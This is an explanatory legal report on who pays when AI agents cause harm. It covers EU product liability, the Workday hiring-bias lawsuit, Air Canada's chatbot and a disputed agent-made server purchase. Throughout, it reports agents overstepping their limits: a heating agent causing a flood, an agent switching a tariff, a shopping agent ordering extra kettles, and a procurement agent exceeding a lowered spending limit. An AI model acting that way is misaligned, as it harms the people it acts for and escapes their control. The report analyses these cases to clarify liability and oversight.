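Giving the agent control of the heating added a hazard. It is harder to say whether the agent maker foresaw the change, since it sells a product that customers are meant to connect to tools of their choice. This gives the agent maker an incentive to consider fewer uses in its risk assessment, because it can then argue more easily that a customer's change created a new product, for which someone else is the manufacturer. The parties might also dispute whether the change was outside the agent maker's control, because one of the directive's tests of control is whether the manufacturer can still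 supply updates.

Hacker and Holweg propose sorting changes by technique. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) reports that they would treat new system prompts and minor retraining as insubstantial, and heavy retraining and jailbreaking as substantial. This may work for deciding when someone has created a new model, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous an agent is. The installer changed a permission without retraining anything, and the agent then flooded a flat.

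Agents also change gradually as they build up memories and gain tools. *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes the mismatch between this continuous change and rules written for separate events as the "deepest structural tension" in current regulation. The directive's recitals cover continuous learning and treat a modified product as newly supplied when the modification is made, but they do not help a court decide when many small changes added up to a substantial one.

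The uncertainty could leave Marta with no one to sue under the Directive. A court might find that the installer's change was too minor to make the installer a manufacturer, while the agent's maker proves that the defect probably came from that change and was outside the maker's control. If the model was not defective either, Marta would have to prove that the installer was careless. If she had reconfigured the agent herself at home, she would not have become a manufacturer, because she was not acting commercially, but she might have weakened her claim.

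### Dividing €30,000 among three companies

Suppose the court finds all three companies liable. The model often ignored temperature limits, the agent maker had not built in a minimum temperature, and the installer had connected the agent to the heating without one. The companies are jointly and severally liable, so Marta can collect the full €30,000 from any of them, but no more than that in total. She chooses the installer because it is nearby.

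A clause that limits the installer's liability to the price of the agent has no effect on an injured person's claim under the directive, unlike the caps in the PocketOS example. A court could reduce the award if Marta had been at fault, for instance by failing to install a safety update, but not on the ground that a hacker had also contributed to the harm by exploiting a flaw in the agent.

National law determines how the companies split the compensation among themselves. Suppose a court sets the agent maker's share at 50%, the model developer's at 30% and the installer's at 20%. The installer pays Marta €30,000, then recovers €15,000 from the agent maker and €9,000 from the model developer.

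If the agent maker is insolvent and pays nothing, Marta still receives the full amount. Under German law, the other two companies generally share the missing €15,000. Dividing it in proportion to their shares, 30 to 20, adds €9,000 to the model developer's bill and €6,000 to the installer's. If national law instead left the whole shortfall with the company that had paid Marta, the installer would bear it alone.

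| Final cost to each company | All solvent | Agent maker insolvent, shortfall shared | Agent maker insolvent, payer bears shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent maker | €15,000 | €0 | €0 |
| Model developer | €9,000 | €18,000 | €9,000 |
| Installer | €6,000 | €12,000 | €21,000 |

Contracts can change these results for the companies. The directive expressly allows a manufacturer to agree not to seek reimbursement from a small software company whose software it uses as a component. Marta could still sue the small company directly.

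If all three companies were insolvent, Marta might recover nothing from them. The directive lets member states set up compensation schemes for such cases but does not require them to. A home insurer might pay for the flood damage and then take over her claim. The directive allows this, even though an insurer could not claim for a loss of its own.

### Losses outside the directive

While Marta was away, the agent also moved her to an electricity tariff that cost her an extra €400. She cannot recover this under the directive, which covers financial loss only if it results from injury, damaged property or destroyed data. Nor does the directive cover the price of six kettles that a shopping agent ordered instead of one. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves a customer to bear an AI agent's losses. A bank that sold an agent under its own brand could be strictly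 liable if the agent injured someone, but not if it only lost that person's money.

Companies cannot claim for their own losses under the directive, so it would not have helped PocketOS or its customers. It also does not cover discrimination or breaches of privacy. Copying data does not destroy it, so people whose private data an agent copies, as happened to users of Hugging Face, have to rely on data protection law instead. People and companies can still bring existing national claims for all these losses, but they often have to prove fault.

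### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

A second directive, the AI Liability Directive, would have made some of those claims easier to prove. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022 for claims based on fault, including those by businesses and those against companies that use AI. Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability* reports that it was meant to fill gaps in product liability law, which doesn't cover discrimination, for example.

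According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, the proposal would have helped claimants by letting courts order AI providers to produce evidence and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output. Claimants would still have had to establish fault, so the proposal would not have helped anyone harmed by an agent whose developer and user had both taken reasonable care.

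In February 2025 the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). It formally did so that October. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, argued that the directive would have led to different rules in different countries, IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025) reports. Her criticism is reasonable, since the directive would have been added to 27 national systems of fault. But those systems already differ, and withdrawing the proposal did not make them more alike.

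In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament, Bertolini (2025) shared the concern about fragmentation but wanted a stronger law. He recommended strict liability for high-risk AI, with a single operator responsible to the victim. Marta would then not have to work out which of three companies counts as a manufacturer. However, the operator might pay first for another company's mistake and would need a workable way to recover the money.

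The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models revived the debate. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says that several members of the European Parliament saw gaps in the protection of people and businesses when AI companies' experiments cause harm. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba, who called the withdrawal "a big mistake" when Parliament debated AI in October 2026, and Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, who compared AI to a phone charger that explodes at home. The new directive already covers damage of that kind, including Marta's. The case for another law is stronger for the financial losses and businesses that the directive leaves out.

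Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. The Act imposes duties on AI companies, and regulators can fine those that break them. But a fine does not compensate the victim, who has to claim damages separately.

### The AI Act as evidence

The AI Act can still help with such a claim. It divides duties between providers, which develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, which use it professionally. For high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, providers must manage risks, keep technical documentation and build in logging and human oversight. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, keep the system's logs and assign competent people to supervise it.

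If a provider broke one of these duties, and the duty was meant to prevent the damage that occurred, the claimant could ask the court to presume a defect. A deployer's breach would not make it liable under the directive, but could be evidence of carelessness in an ordinary negligence claim. The logs would be useful in either case.

This help will arrive late, because in 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Until then, a claimant cannot base the presumption on a breach of those duties, though she might cite them as a sign of the safety that people can expect. Marta's heating agent may never count as high-risk. Duties for developers of general-purpose models already apply, and Uuk says the Commission gained power to enforce them in August 2026, but a court probably would not regard them as safety rules meant to prevent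 burst pipes.

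## Mobley v. Workday: how rejected job applicants reached the software vendor

The EU's product liability rules do not cover discrimination, so a job applicant who blames biased software for his rejections needs a different kind of law. In the United States, Derek Mobley is relying on civil rights statutes that Congress passed long before employers had such software. He is suing Workday, which supplies software for managing job applications, rather than the employers that rejected him. The judge has decided that the law allows such a claim, but nobody has yet proved that Workday's software discriminates.

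### More than 100 rejections

Mobley is an African American man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) sets out his allegations. Since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools, and had been rejected each time. One job, at Hewlett Packard, had the same requirements as the work he was already doing there as a contractor. Another company, Unum, rejected him at 1:50 a.m., 55 minutes after he applied.

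Mobley concluded that software was rejecting him. He alleges that Workday's tools rely on biased training data and can detect his race and age from his CV, which listed a 1995 degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college. Many employers also required Workday-branded tests, and he argues that people with depression tend to do worse on them.

The weight of Mobley's hundred straight rejections as evidence depends on how often similar applicants succeed. If he had a 5% chance of getting through each time, and the results were independent, the chance of 100 straight rejections would be about 0.6% (0.95¹⁰⁰). With a 2% chance each time, it would be about 13%. The results are probably not independent, though, because a weakness in his CV would count against him in every application. His record was enough to start a lawsuit, but to win it he needs to know how other applicants fared.

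### Why Workday may count as an "agent"

The federal laws that Mobley cites prohibit discrimination by employers and employment agencies, and Workday said it was neither. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because it did not allege enough to support any of his theories, according to Clearinghouse's chronology of the case, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. He added detail, and on 12 July 2024 she let the main claims proceed.

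Lin's decision depended on the statutes' definition of "employer", which includes "any agent of" an employer. An agent in this legal sense is a person or company to which someone else delegates a function. The alleged agent is therefore the company Workday, which uses its software to do the delegated work. Lin held that a company can be liable as an employer if employers have delegated one of their traditional functions to it, such as rejecting applicants or choosing whom to interview. The employers do not escape liability by delegating.

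Delegation separates Workday from other software suppliers. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and rejects everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because its product played no part in choosing whom to hire. Mobley alleges that Workday's tools do play a part, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. Lin saw no reason to treat a company that screens with AI differently from one that pays people to read CVs.

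Workday argued at the hearing that the word "agent" in the statutes only makes employers liable for what their agents do, and doesn't make the agents themselves liable. Lin replied that Workday had raised the point too late and that it conflicted with the wording of the statutes. She also described a hypothetical vendor that secretly programs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers using the tool would not have discriminated intentionally, because they would not know about the screening, so it appeared that nobody would be liable unless the vendor could be liable as an agent.

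The example is a good reason to read the word broadly, but it fits Mobley's own case less well. Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because he had alleged no facts suggesting that Workday intended to discriminate. His claims of disparate impact survived. These allege that a practice puts a protected group at a significant disadvantage, whatever anyone intended, and an employer can be liable for that without knowing how its software works. Mobley's difficulty was more practical. Workday was the one company connected with all the rejections, and without a claim against it he would have had to sue many employers in different industries.

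Lin rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, because such an agency finds workers for employers. Mobley had found the vacancies himself, on sites such as LinkedIn, before he reached Workday's platform. She did not need to decide a third theory, that Workday was an "indirect employer" that controlled his access to jobs.

The Ninth Circuit later treated Perplexity's shopping assistant as a tool of the customer who switched it on. Workday might prefer that approach, but that case was about who "accesses" a computer. The employment statutes use the word "agent", so a court has to ask who carries out the employer's work.

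### Who makes the hiring decision?

Workday maintains that its customers decide which applicants to reject. In filings of 10 November 2026, it called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" the applicants challenge. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings, which name three disputed features. Candidate Skills Match compares a CV with a job advertisement, Spotlight measures how well an application fits the vacancy, and Fetch suggests past applicants to recruiters. Each customer decides whether to switch them on. Workday argues that because recruiters make the rejection decisions, a court could determine only job by job whether Workday had acted as an employer's agent.

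The plaintiffs reply that software can take part in a decision without making the final decision. Lin accepted this as a legal theory in May 2025. Candidate Skills Match rates applicants as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", and she thought that someone rated "low" could have been denied a recommendation even if the software could not reject anyone by itself. She did not decide whether a "fair" rating would also count as a denial.

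Neither position can be right for every employer. A recruiter who never opens an application marked "low" has in effect let Workday's software reject it, while one who reads every application and ignores the ratings has delegated very little. Lin reasoned in 2025 that all the applicants shared one question, whether the system puts people over 40 at a disadvantage. That reasoning works well for the software's effect but is less satisfactory on delegation, which depends on what each employer left to Workday.

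Workday also told HR Dive (2026) that it does not train its tools to use or identify characteristics such as race or age. That would help against an accusation of deliberate bias, but less against a claim of disparate impact, because a tool that isn't given an applicant's age may still give weight to something that correlates with age, such as a long work history.

In June 2026, Lin also allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Workday wanted its liability to depend on whether its customers were liable. Lin held that under California law an agent is directly liable for its own part in hiring. The applicants therefore do not have to prove a case against each employer first.

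### How 15,000 people joined

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) allowed Mobley to invite others to join his claim of age discrimination. People must opt in to a collective action, unlike a class action, which can include people who have done nothing. Mobley's is open to anyone aged 40 or over who applied through Workday's platform from 24 September 2020 onwards and was "denied" a recommendation. Applicants were "denied" if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received that result or Workday rejected the application automatically.

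In certifying the case at this stage, Lin considered only whether the applicants had plausibly alleged that one common system affected them all, not whether discrimination had occurred. Certification meant that others would be told about the case and invited to join. Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the period, so the invitation might reach hundreds of millions of people. Lin answered that if discrimination had been widespread, that was no reason to leave people uninformed. The 1.1 billion figure is also a poor guide to how many people could join, because it counts applications rather than people and includes applications from younger people and applications to employers that never used the AI features.

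An applicant usually cannot tell whether an employer had switched those features on. Mobley knew that he was dealing with Workday, because its name appeared in web addresses and on the tests, but he had to infer automation from the hour at which rejections arrived. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Opt-In Plan* (2025) dealt with the problem in three stages:

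1. Applicants filled in an online form listing every employer to which they had applied through Workday since September 2020.
2. An independent administrator compared the form with Workday's list of customers that had used the AI features, and told applicants whether they could join.
3. The lawyers asked those employers how the software had rated each person who joined.

The last stage means giving applicants' names to companies where they may still want to work, which could easily deter them. The plaintiffs also had to pay to advertise the case on social media, because Lin did not require Workday to post a notice on its platform. Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to opt in, according to KCCR's *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software*. More than 15,000 applicants opted in.

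### Evidence that neither company will hand over

To prove disparate impact, the plaintiffs need to compare how the software treated older and younger applicants. Workday hosts the applications. In 2025 Lin thought Workday could probably retrieve enough data to notify people, because its customer contracts made an exception for court orders.

A year later, the plaintiffs failed to get the same kind of data as evidence. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that Laurel Beeler, a magistrate judge who decided evidence disputes in the case, ruled on 29 May 2026 that Workday did not have the control over its customers' data that the court rules require. Her reason was that Workday had no right to obtain the data on demand. Some customers had already told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for it.

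Beeler also let Workday withhold its own tests for bias. Its lawyers had selected the data for those tests and used the results to give legal advice, so the results were confidential communications between lawyer and client. Maatman and his colleagues, who advise employers, recommend that other companies organise their testing in the same way. This is sound advice for a company that expects a lawsuit, but it lets the people best placed to know whether a tool is biased withhold that information from those it may have harmed. The plaintiffs won access to reports on the make-up of Workday's own workforce, because Workday uses the same tools when it hires.

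Workday now relies on gaps in the evidence. In its November filings, it points out that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. It argues that, for most of the 15,000 applicants, there is no evidence that the AI features ever scored them. It also says the applicants describe the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison proves little by itself, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing. A difference in the rates between the two groups of employers could still matter, but the plaintiffs have the burden of showing it.

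### Where the case stands

| Issue | What the court has decided | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's liability | A vendor can be liable as an employer's agent | Whether employers in fact delegated screening to Workday |
| Age claims by applicants | The federal age law allows them to claim disparate impact | Whether a higher court will agree |
| Suing together | Applicants over 40 may do so provisionally | Whether the group stays together, and whether classes based on race, sex, age and disability may join the case |
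| Discrimination | The allegations are plausible | Whether the software put anyone at a disadvantage |

The second row concerns whether job applicants, as well as employees, can claim disparate impact under the age law. Two federal appeals courts in other circuits have held that only employees can. Lin disagreed in March 2026. In July, Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported that she had refused to let Workday appeal the point to the Ninth Circuit immediately. If the Ninth Circuit eventually sides with Workday, the federal age claim that the 15,000 applicants joined will fail, but the race and disability claims do not depend on this question.

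Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027. Workday wants her to break up the group suing over age discrimination, so that its members must sue one by one. Few would find that worthwhile over a job they might not have got anyway. Applicants can ask for an order to stop the practice without showing that they were qualified for any particular job, because the injury is having to compete on unequal terms. Lin has suggested that the court could decide on damages afterwards, person by person, so money may come late even if the group stays together and wins.

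Mobley began by filing a complaint in June 2021 with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, according to *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (Mealey's, 2025). By the hearing, he will have gone five years and nine months without a decision on whether the software discriminated against him.

### Faster remedies

A complaint to a regulator costs the applicant little, but the regulator has to be willing to act. The EEOC supported Mobley with a brief in 2024. However, Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that the agency had not itself sued over an employer's use of AI, even before Executive Order 14281. President Trump issued that order in April 2025 to move federal agencies away from disparate-impact cases, the only kind of federal claim Mobley has left.

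The GDPR, which has applied in the EU since May 2018, gives applicants more ways to examine and challenge a rejection. Suppose Nora applies for a job in Dublin at midnight and receives a rejection an hour later. If the employer leaves decisions with such serious effects entirely to software, it must tell her so and give her meaningful information about the logic involved. It may automate the decision in this way only if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or she has explicitly agreed. Where the employer relies on a contract or her agreement, she can give her side, contest the decision and insist that a person review it. She can also demand a copy of her data, including any rating, which the employer must normally provide within a month, and she can complain to the data protection authority without paying a lawyer.

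The right to human review covers only decisions that software makes alone, so the employer may answer, as Workday does, that a recruiter decided. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this defence in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, when it held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score. The same reasoning could apply to a "low" rating that recruiters routinely follow. In 2025 the court added that an explanation must describe how the system used the person's data in terms that person can understand, and that providing only a formula is not enough.

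With these rights, Nora would learn within weeks what Mobley has spent years trying to find out, and she might get a mistake corrected, such as software misreading her qualifications. The rights would help much less against discrimination, because her own rating does not show how the software treated other applicants, and a reviewer who sees only that rating may confirm it.

American applicants have narrower rights that vary from place to place. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers to notify candidates before using certain hiring tools and to publish the results of a yearly bias audit. It does not entitle candidates to an explanation of their own results or to human review. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) puts the penalty at up to $1,500 per violation per day, but the state comptroller found in December 2025 that enforcement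 was ineffective.

In another California lawsuit, HR Dive reports, the plaintiffs claim that Eightfold AI gathered information about job applicants without their knowledge and ranked them by "likelihood of success". They argue that these rankings are consumer reports, like credit reports. If the court agrees, federal law would let applicants across the country see the reports and dispute errors in them.

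### Moffatt's C$812

Jake Moffatt, the Air Canada passenger who relied on a chatbot's wrong answer, won his claim much more easily. In November 2022, the chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days, but the airline did not give the discount after a passenger had travelled. In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online, ordered Air Canada to pay him C$812.02, which covered the C$650.88 difference in fare, interest and tribunal fees.

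Air Canada pointed out that the chatbot had linked to another page of its website that stated the rule correctly. The tribunal replied that the airline had not explained why customers should trust one part of its site more than another, or why they should check one against the other. The airline had to take reasonable care that the chatbot's answers were accurate, and it had not done so.

Moffatt knew whom to sue, had a screenshot of the chatbot's plainly wrong answer, and could calculate his loss from two fares. To prove that the chatbot gave worse answers to older passengers, he would have needed thousands of other people's conversations, and a small-claims tribunal could have done little to help him get them.

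Moffatt did not have to find out who had built the chatbot or what had gone wrong inside it. If Air Canada thought its supplier was to blame, it could take that up with the supplier after paying Moffatt.

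## A disputed purchase between two companies: audit records and ways to undo the deal

Jake Moffatt could prove his case with a screenshot because he had taken part in the conversation. When agents bargain for companies on both sides, there may be no person who reads the exchange until the goods are on their way. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises a procurement agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware in an online marketplace, where each supplier has a selling agent. Maintenance problems stretch the negotiation over several days. Partway through, the company realises that it meant to authorise only $10,000 and corrects the limit in its permission system. But the agent checked its limit only once, at the start, and closes a deal above the new limit.

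Reid and colleagues do not give a price, so suppose the agent buys eight servers at $2,000 each, for a total of $16,000. That price and all the other details of the case below are invented.

### What each company would have on file

| Time | Buyer's records | Seller's records | Marketplace's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | Manager sets limit at $20,000; agent PA-7 reads it | None | None |
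| Monday 09:10 | PA-7 asks for a quote for eight servers | Request arrives from account 5521 | Account 5521 opens session 880 with account 3094 |
| Tuesday 13:00 | PA-7 loses its connection | Selling agent loses its connection | Maintenance begins |
| Wednesday 14:00 | Manager lowers limit to $10,000 | None | None |
| Thursday 11:20 | PA-7 accepts $16,000 | Order 7713 booked at $16,000 | Session 880 closes at $16,000 |
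| Thursday 12:05 | None | Warehouse sets aside eight servers for order 7713 | None |
| Thursday 15:00 | Manager sees the purchase and objects | Objection arrives | Dispute opens |

All three sets of records agree on the price and the time, so nobody can deny that the agents made a deal. But the records use different identifiers, which makes their entries harder to link. The buyer's records list its agent as PA-7, while the seller's and the marketplace's list it only as account 5521. The order number appears in one company's records and the session number in another's. Somebody could match these entries by hand, but a company whose agents make hundreds of purchases a day would find many near matches.

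The Wednesday entry is a bigger problem because only the buyer recorded the lower limit, in a system it runs and can edit. If server prices fell on Thursday afternoon, the seller might suspect that the manager regretted the purchase, entered a lower limit that evening and dated it Wednesday. The buyer's permission system also records only what the limit was, and PA-7's log only what the agent did, so neither shows which limit PA-7 was using on Thursday.

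### Repairing the trail

The buyer could start by giving PA-7 a credential that ties it to the company. The seller could then check that it was dealing with the buyer's agent and not a thief with the account password. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that people often share their own passwords with agents instead. If the manager had done that, her objection on Thursday would look as if she had changed her mind. However, proof of the agent's identity does not show what it may spend.

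Each company could also sign its entries. Software signs a record by using a secret key to attach a mark that anyone can check but only the key's holder can make. If both agents signed the final terms, the buyer could not later say that it had agreed to $14,000. A signature would be much weaker evidence for the Wednesday entry, because the buyer would be signing its own record and could put any date on it.

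A tamper-evident log deals with the date. The software computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, from each entry together with the previous fingerprint:

*h*ₙ = hash(*h*ₙ₋₁, entry *n*)

Inserting or altering an entry changes every later fingerprint. The buyer runs the log and could recompute them all, so it also has to send the latest fingerprint to an outsider at regular intervals. Suppose it sends one to the marketplace at 18:00 on Wednesday. The buyer's entries will reproduce that fingerprint if the lower limit was already in the log, but not if the manager added it on Thursday. The marketplace can hold the fingerprint without learning the limit.

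All of this helps people argue about the purchase afterwards, but only a fresh check of authority would have prevented it. PA-7 would check its current limit with the permission system just before accepting, find that it was $10,000, and either decline or ask the manager. A commenter on the NIST post thought that most of the remaining practical work was in this gap between being authorised at the start and still being authorised later.

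Even then, the manager might lower the limit in the seconds between the check and the acceptance. The company could avoid this by having the permission system approve one purchase from one seller at one price, with the approval expiring after a few minutes. NIST points to newer specifications that could help, including Rich Authorization Requests, which allow much more specific permissions than ordinary access tokens do.

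The marketplace could refuse any acceptance without such an approval. But it should not show the seller the limit, because a seller who knew that PA-7 could spend $20,000 would have little reason to settle for $16,000. Reid and colleagues describe cryptographic methods that let an agent prove it has enough funds without revealing its balance. The same methods could confirm that a price was within the agent's limit.

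They also suggest that both agents state the agreed terms in a fixed format before committing, so that a person can review them. The review would be worth the manager's time for a $16,000 purchase, but not for every box of paper.

### What a signed record leaves open

A signature shows that a company vouched for an entry, but the entry may still be false. The seller could sign a record of dispatching eight servers but send an empty lorry. A thief who had copied the buyer's secret key could produce valid signatures.

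The log may also be incomplete. The chain of fingerprints would reveal a removed entry, but not one the software never recorded. Comparing the marketplace's log with the buyer's would reveal a gap if, for example, the marketplace had recorded 41 messages and the buyer only 40. But the marketplace's records would not show any emails the two agents had exchanged outside it.

The two companies might sign the same terms but interpret them differently. For example, "delivery: Friday" could mean that the servers leave the warehouse on Friday or that they arrive that day. Reid and colleagues therefore want marketplaces to define such terms for everyone who trades there.

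Signatures also don't explain why PA-7 never checked its limit again. Cranefield and Oren repeat a distinction between financial accounts, which set out information according to a standard, and narrative accounts, which are meant to justify what someone did. PA-7's own explanation would be a narrative account, even if PA-7 signed it. A record of every request PA-7 sent to the permission system would be much better evidence, and would show a single request on Monday morning.

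### How far the standards have got

In February 2026, NIST announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative, which aims to help industry develop standards and help the United States lead in international standards bodies, to encourage open-source protocols, and to advance research on the security and identity of agents. In a draft from the same month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to make agents' logs tamper-proof and how to tie an agent's actions to a person's authorisation. NIST had not yet recommended an answer to either question.

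Since then NIST has mostly gathered opinions and explained principles. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* that commenters on agent security wanted the government to offer guidance, help companies share information and promote standards. In August NIST was still planning the main publications of its identity project, and in October Booth (2026) published a second blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

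The project is meant to produce a practical guide, but its first phase covers agents inside an organisation and excludes external agents from untrusted sources. It should therefore help the buyer fix PA-7's permission check sooner than it helps the buyer and seller join their records.

Other bodies are working on ways to join audit records across companies. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, describes a session on tracing delegation and interactions between agents at the November meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF uses this type of session to explore a topic before deciding whether to set up a working group, so a finished standard is probably some way off.

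In an earlier post, *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, Flanagan (2026) names six other organisations working on AI standards and adds that the work of the IETF and the W3C, the web's main standards body, overlaps less than one might expect. Reid and colleagues are more worried, because if Microsoft, Amazon and Google implement agent identity differently, two companies in the same marketplace may be unable to check each other's credentials.

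Logging has a more developed starting point in OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose tools record how a request travels through software. Srinivasan explains in a June 2026 post on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog that OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents standardise how to trace their actions, tool calls and decisions. Companies can already use these conventions, but the project released them as a development version, so field names may change.

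OpenTelemetry gives each task a trace number that can be passed between companies with a request. If PA-7 and the selling agent both kept that number, their entries would be easy to match. But the seller's software can discard it, and OpenTelemetry's conventions do not require signatures. They also leave out the text of messages by default, because it may be sensitive. Engineers designed OpenTelemetry to find faults, so a company that wants evidence for a dispute has to add the signatures and fingerprints itself.

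Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. Srinivasan calls it the first government framework specifically for agentic AI. It advises companies to limit an agent's powers in advance, make people accountable for it, and require human approval at important points, such as payments. The buyer would have avoided the dispute by requiring such approval. But the framework is voluntary, and ignoring it would not by itself make the buyer liable. A marketplace could make parts of the framework compulsory by writing them into its terms.

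Srinivasan thinks most of the necessary technology exists, but that a law requiring companies to use it is missing. She proposes recording, at every handoff between agents, which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it. This list is good for investigating harm that several developers' agents caused together, but it omits the agent's authority at the time, which is the most useful item for a dispute like this one.

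### Who pays for the log, and who may read it?

Shared logs can expose trade secrets. PA-7's records might show the highest price the buyer would pay and which other suppliers it approached. Both would help the seller in the next negotiation. Each company should therefore keep its own entries and share only the fingerprints. The software should add a random value to each entry before computing its fingerprint. Otherwise the seller could compute the fingerprint for every round-number price limit and see which one matched.

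If a dispute arises, the buyer can reveal a single entry and keep the others private. To allow this, the software can combine fingerprints in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until one is left, instead of using a simple chain. The buyer can then prove that the Wednesday entry belongs to a log of a million entries by showing that entry and about 20 fingerprints (2²⁰ is just over a million).

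Personal data is a harder problem, because the instructions people give to agents can reveal a lot about them. Flanagan compares knowing that someone visited several airline websites with knowing that they asked an agent for a flight that suited their medical condition, cost less than a certain amount and got them to a job interview without their employer finding out. She fears that identifiers meant to build trust in agents will let companies connect a person's activities across many services.

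She also points out that an agent can prove its authority without naming the person who gave it. The seller needs to know which company will pay for the servers, but not which manager set the limit. An agent could also use a different identifier with each counterparty, and a trusted body could link them if a dispute required it. This protects people from the counterparties but gives the trusted body a great deal of power.

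Whether the records are worth their cost depends on the purchase. If one purchase in 1,000 leads to a dispute, and joined records save $6,000 in investigation and legal fees each time, they are worth about $6 per purchase. For a $40 order of printer paper, it would not make sense to spend more than $40 on a dispute, so at the same dispute rate the records are worth at most four cents. This is a reason to doubt Srinivasan's proposal to log every handoff, and a reason to require full records only above some level of risk. Price alone would be a poor measure of that risk, since an agent placing a $40 order might also disclose a customer's address.

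The marketplace is the obvious organisation to run a shared log, but it has its own interests. If it charges sellers 5% of each sale, cancelling this deal would cost it $800. It might also sell servers itself and learn from the log what its competitors charge. Tamper-evident records would stop it from secretly changing an entry, but not from using the information in the log.

An outside auditor should therefore test the log regularly and have the power to publish the findings. Cranefield and Oren note that state auditors in ancient Greece and Egypt checked accounts against clear standards. Agents' logs have no such standards yet, so an auditor would first have to agree with the marketplace on what a good log is.

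In a dispute, the buyer and the seller should each see the agreed terms and their own records. An arbitrator should be able to see both companies' relevant entries, including the buyer's limit, without showing either company the other's. Rival suppliers should see none of this, because agents that can read one another's prices may learn to keep prices high. Regulators and courts could still use their legal powers to demand records.

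### Is the buyer bound?

Under American law, the buyer is probably bound by PA-7's deal. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person was aware of the agents' actions. The federal E-SIGN Act also stops courts from rejecting a contract solely because electronic agents formed it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the party concerned. The buyer set up PA-7, gave it an account and sent it to negotiate, so its actions should be easy to attribute to the buyer.

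The buyer's best argument is that PA-7 no longer had authority to spend $16,000. This argument would usually fail if PA-7 were a human purchasing officer. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a company has to honour a deal if its own conduct led the other side to reasonably believe that its representative had authority, even if the company had secretly limited that authority. The buyer put PA-7 in the marketplace on Monday and told nobody outside the company about Wednesday's change.

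Strictly, the doctrine applies only to representatives who are people or companies. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. This does not help the buyer, which would have to argue that its own instrument lacked its permission. Courts have little experience with software that negotiates as freely as PA-7, but treating it as either a representative or an instrument favours the seller.

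The result could change if the seller knew about the lower limit or had good reason to suspect a mistake. The seller would have had good reason if, for example, PA-7 had agreed to pay $160,000 for eight ordinary servers. The United Nations' 2024 model law on automated contracting includes a similar optional rule. It would stop a party from relying on the other side's automated action if the other side could not reasonably have expected that action and the party knew, or should have known, this. A model law has no force until a country adopts it. In any case, $16,000 was an ordinary price for eight servers, and the seller had no reason to be suspicious.

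The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act's rules on mistakes do not fit this case. One protects an individual who makes an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent and gets no chance to correct it, but here the buyer is a company and its own agent made the purchase. Another rule applies if the parties agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only one of them followed it. That party can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following the procedure too. If the marketplace required a fresh check of authority, the buyer skipped it and so cannot use this rule.

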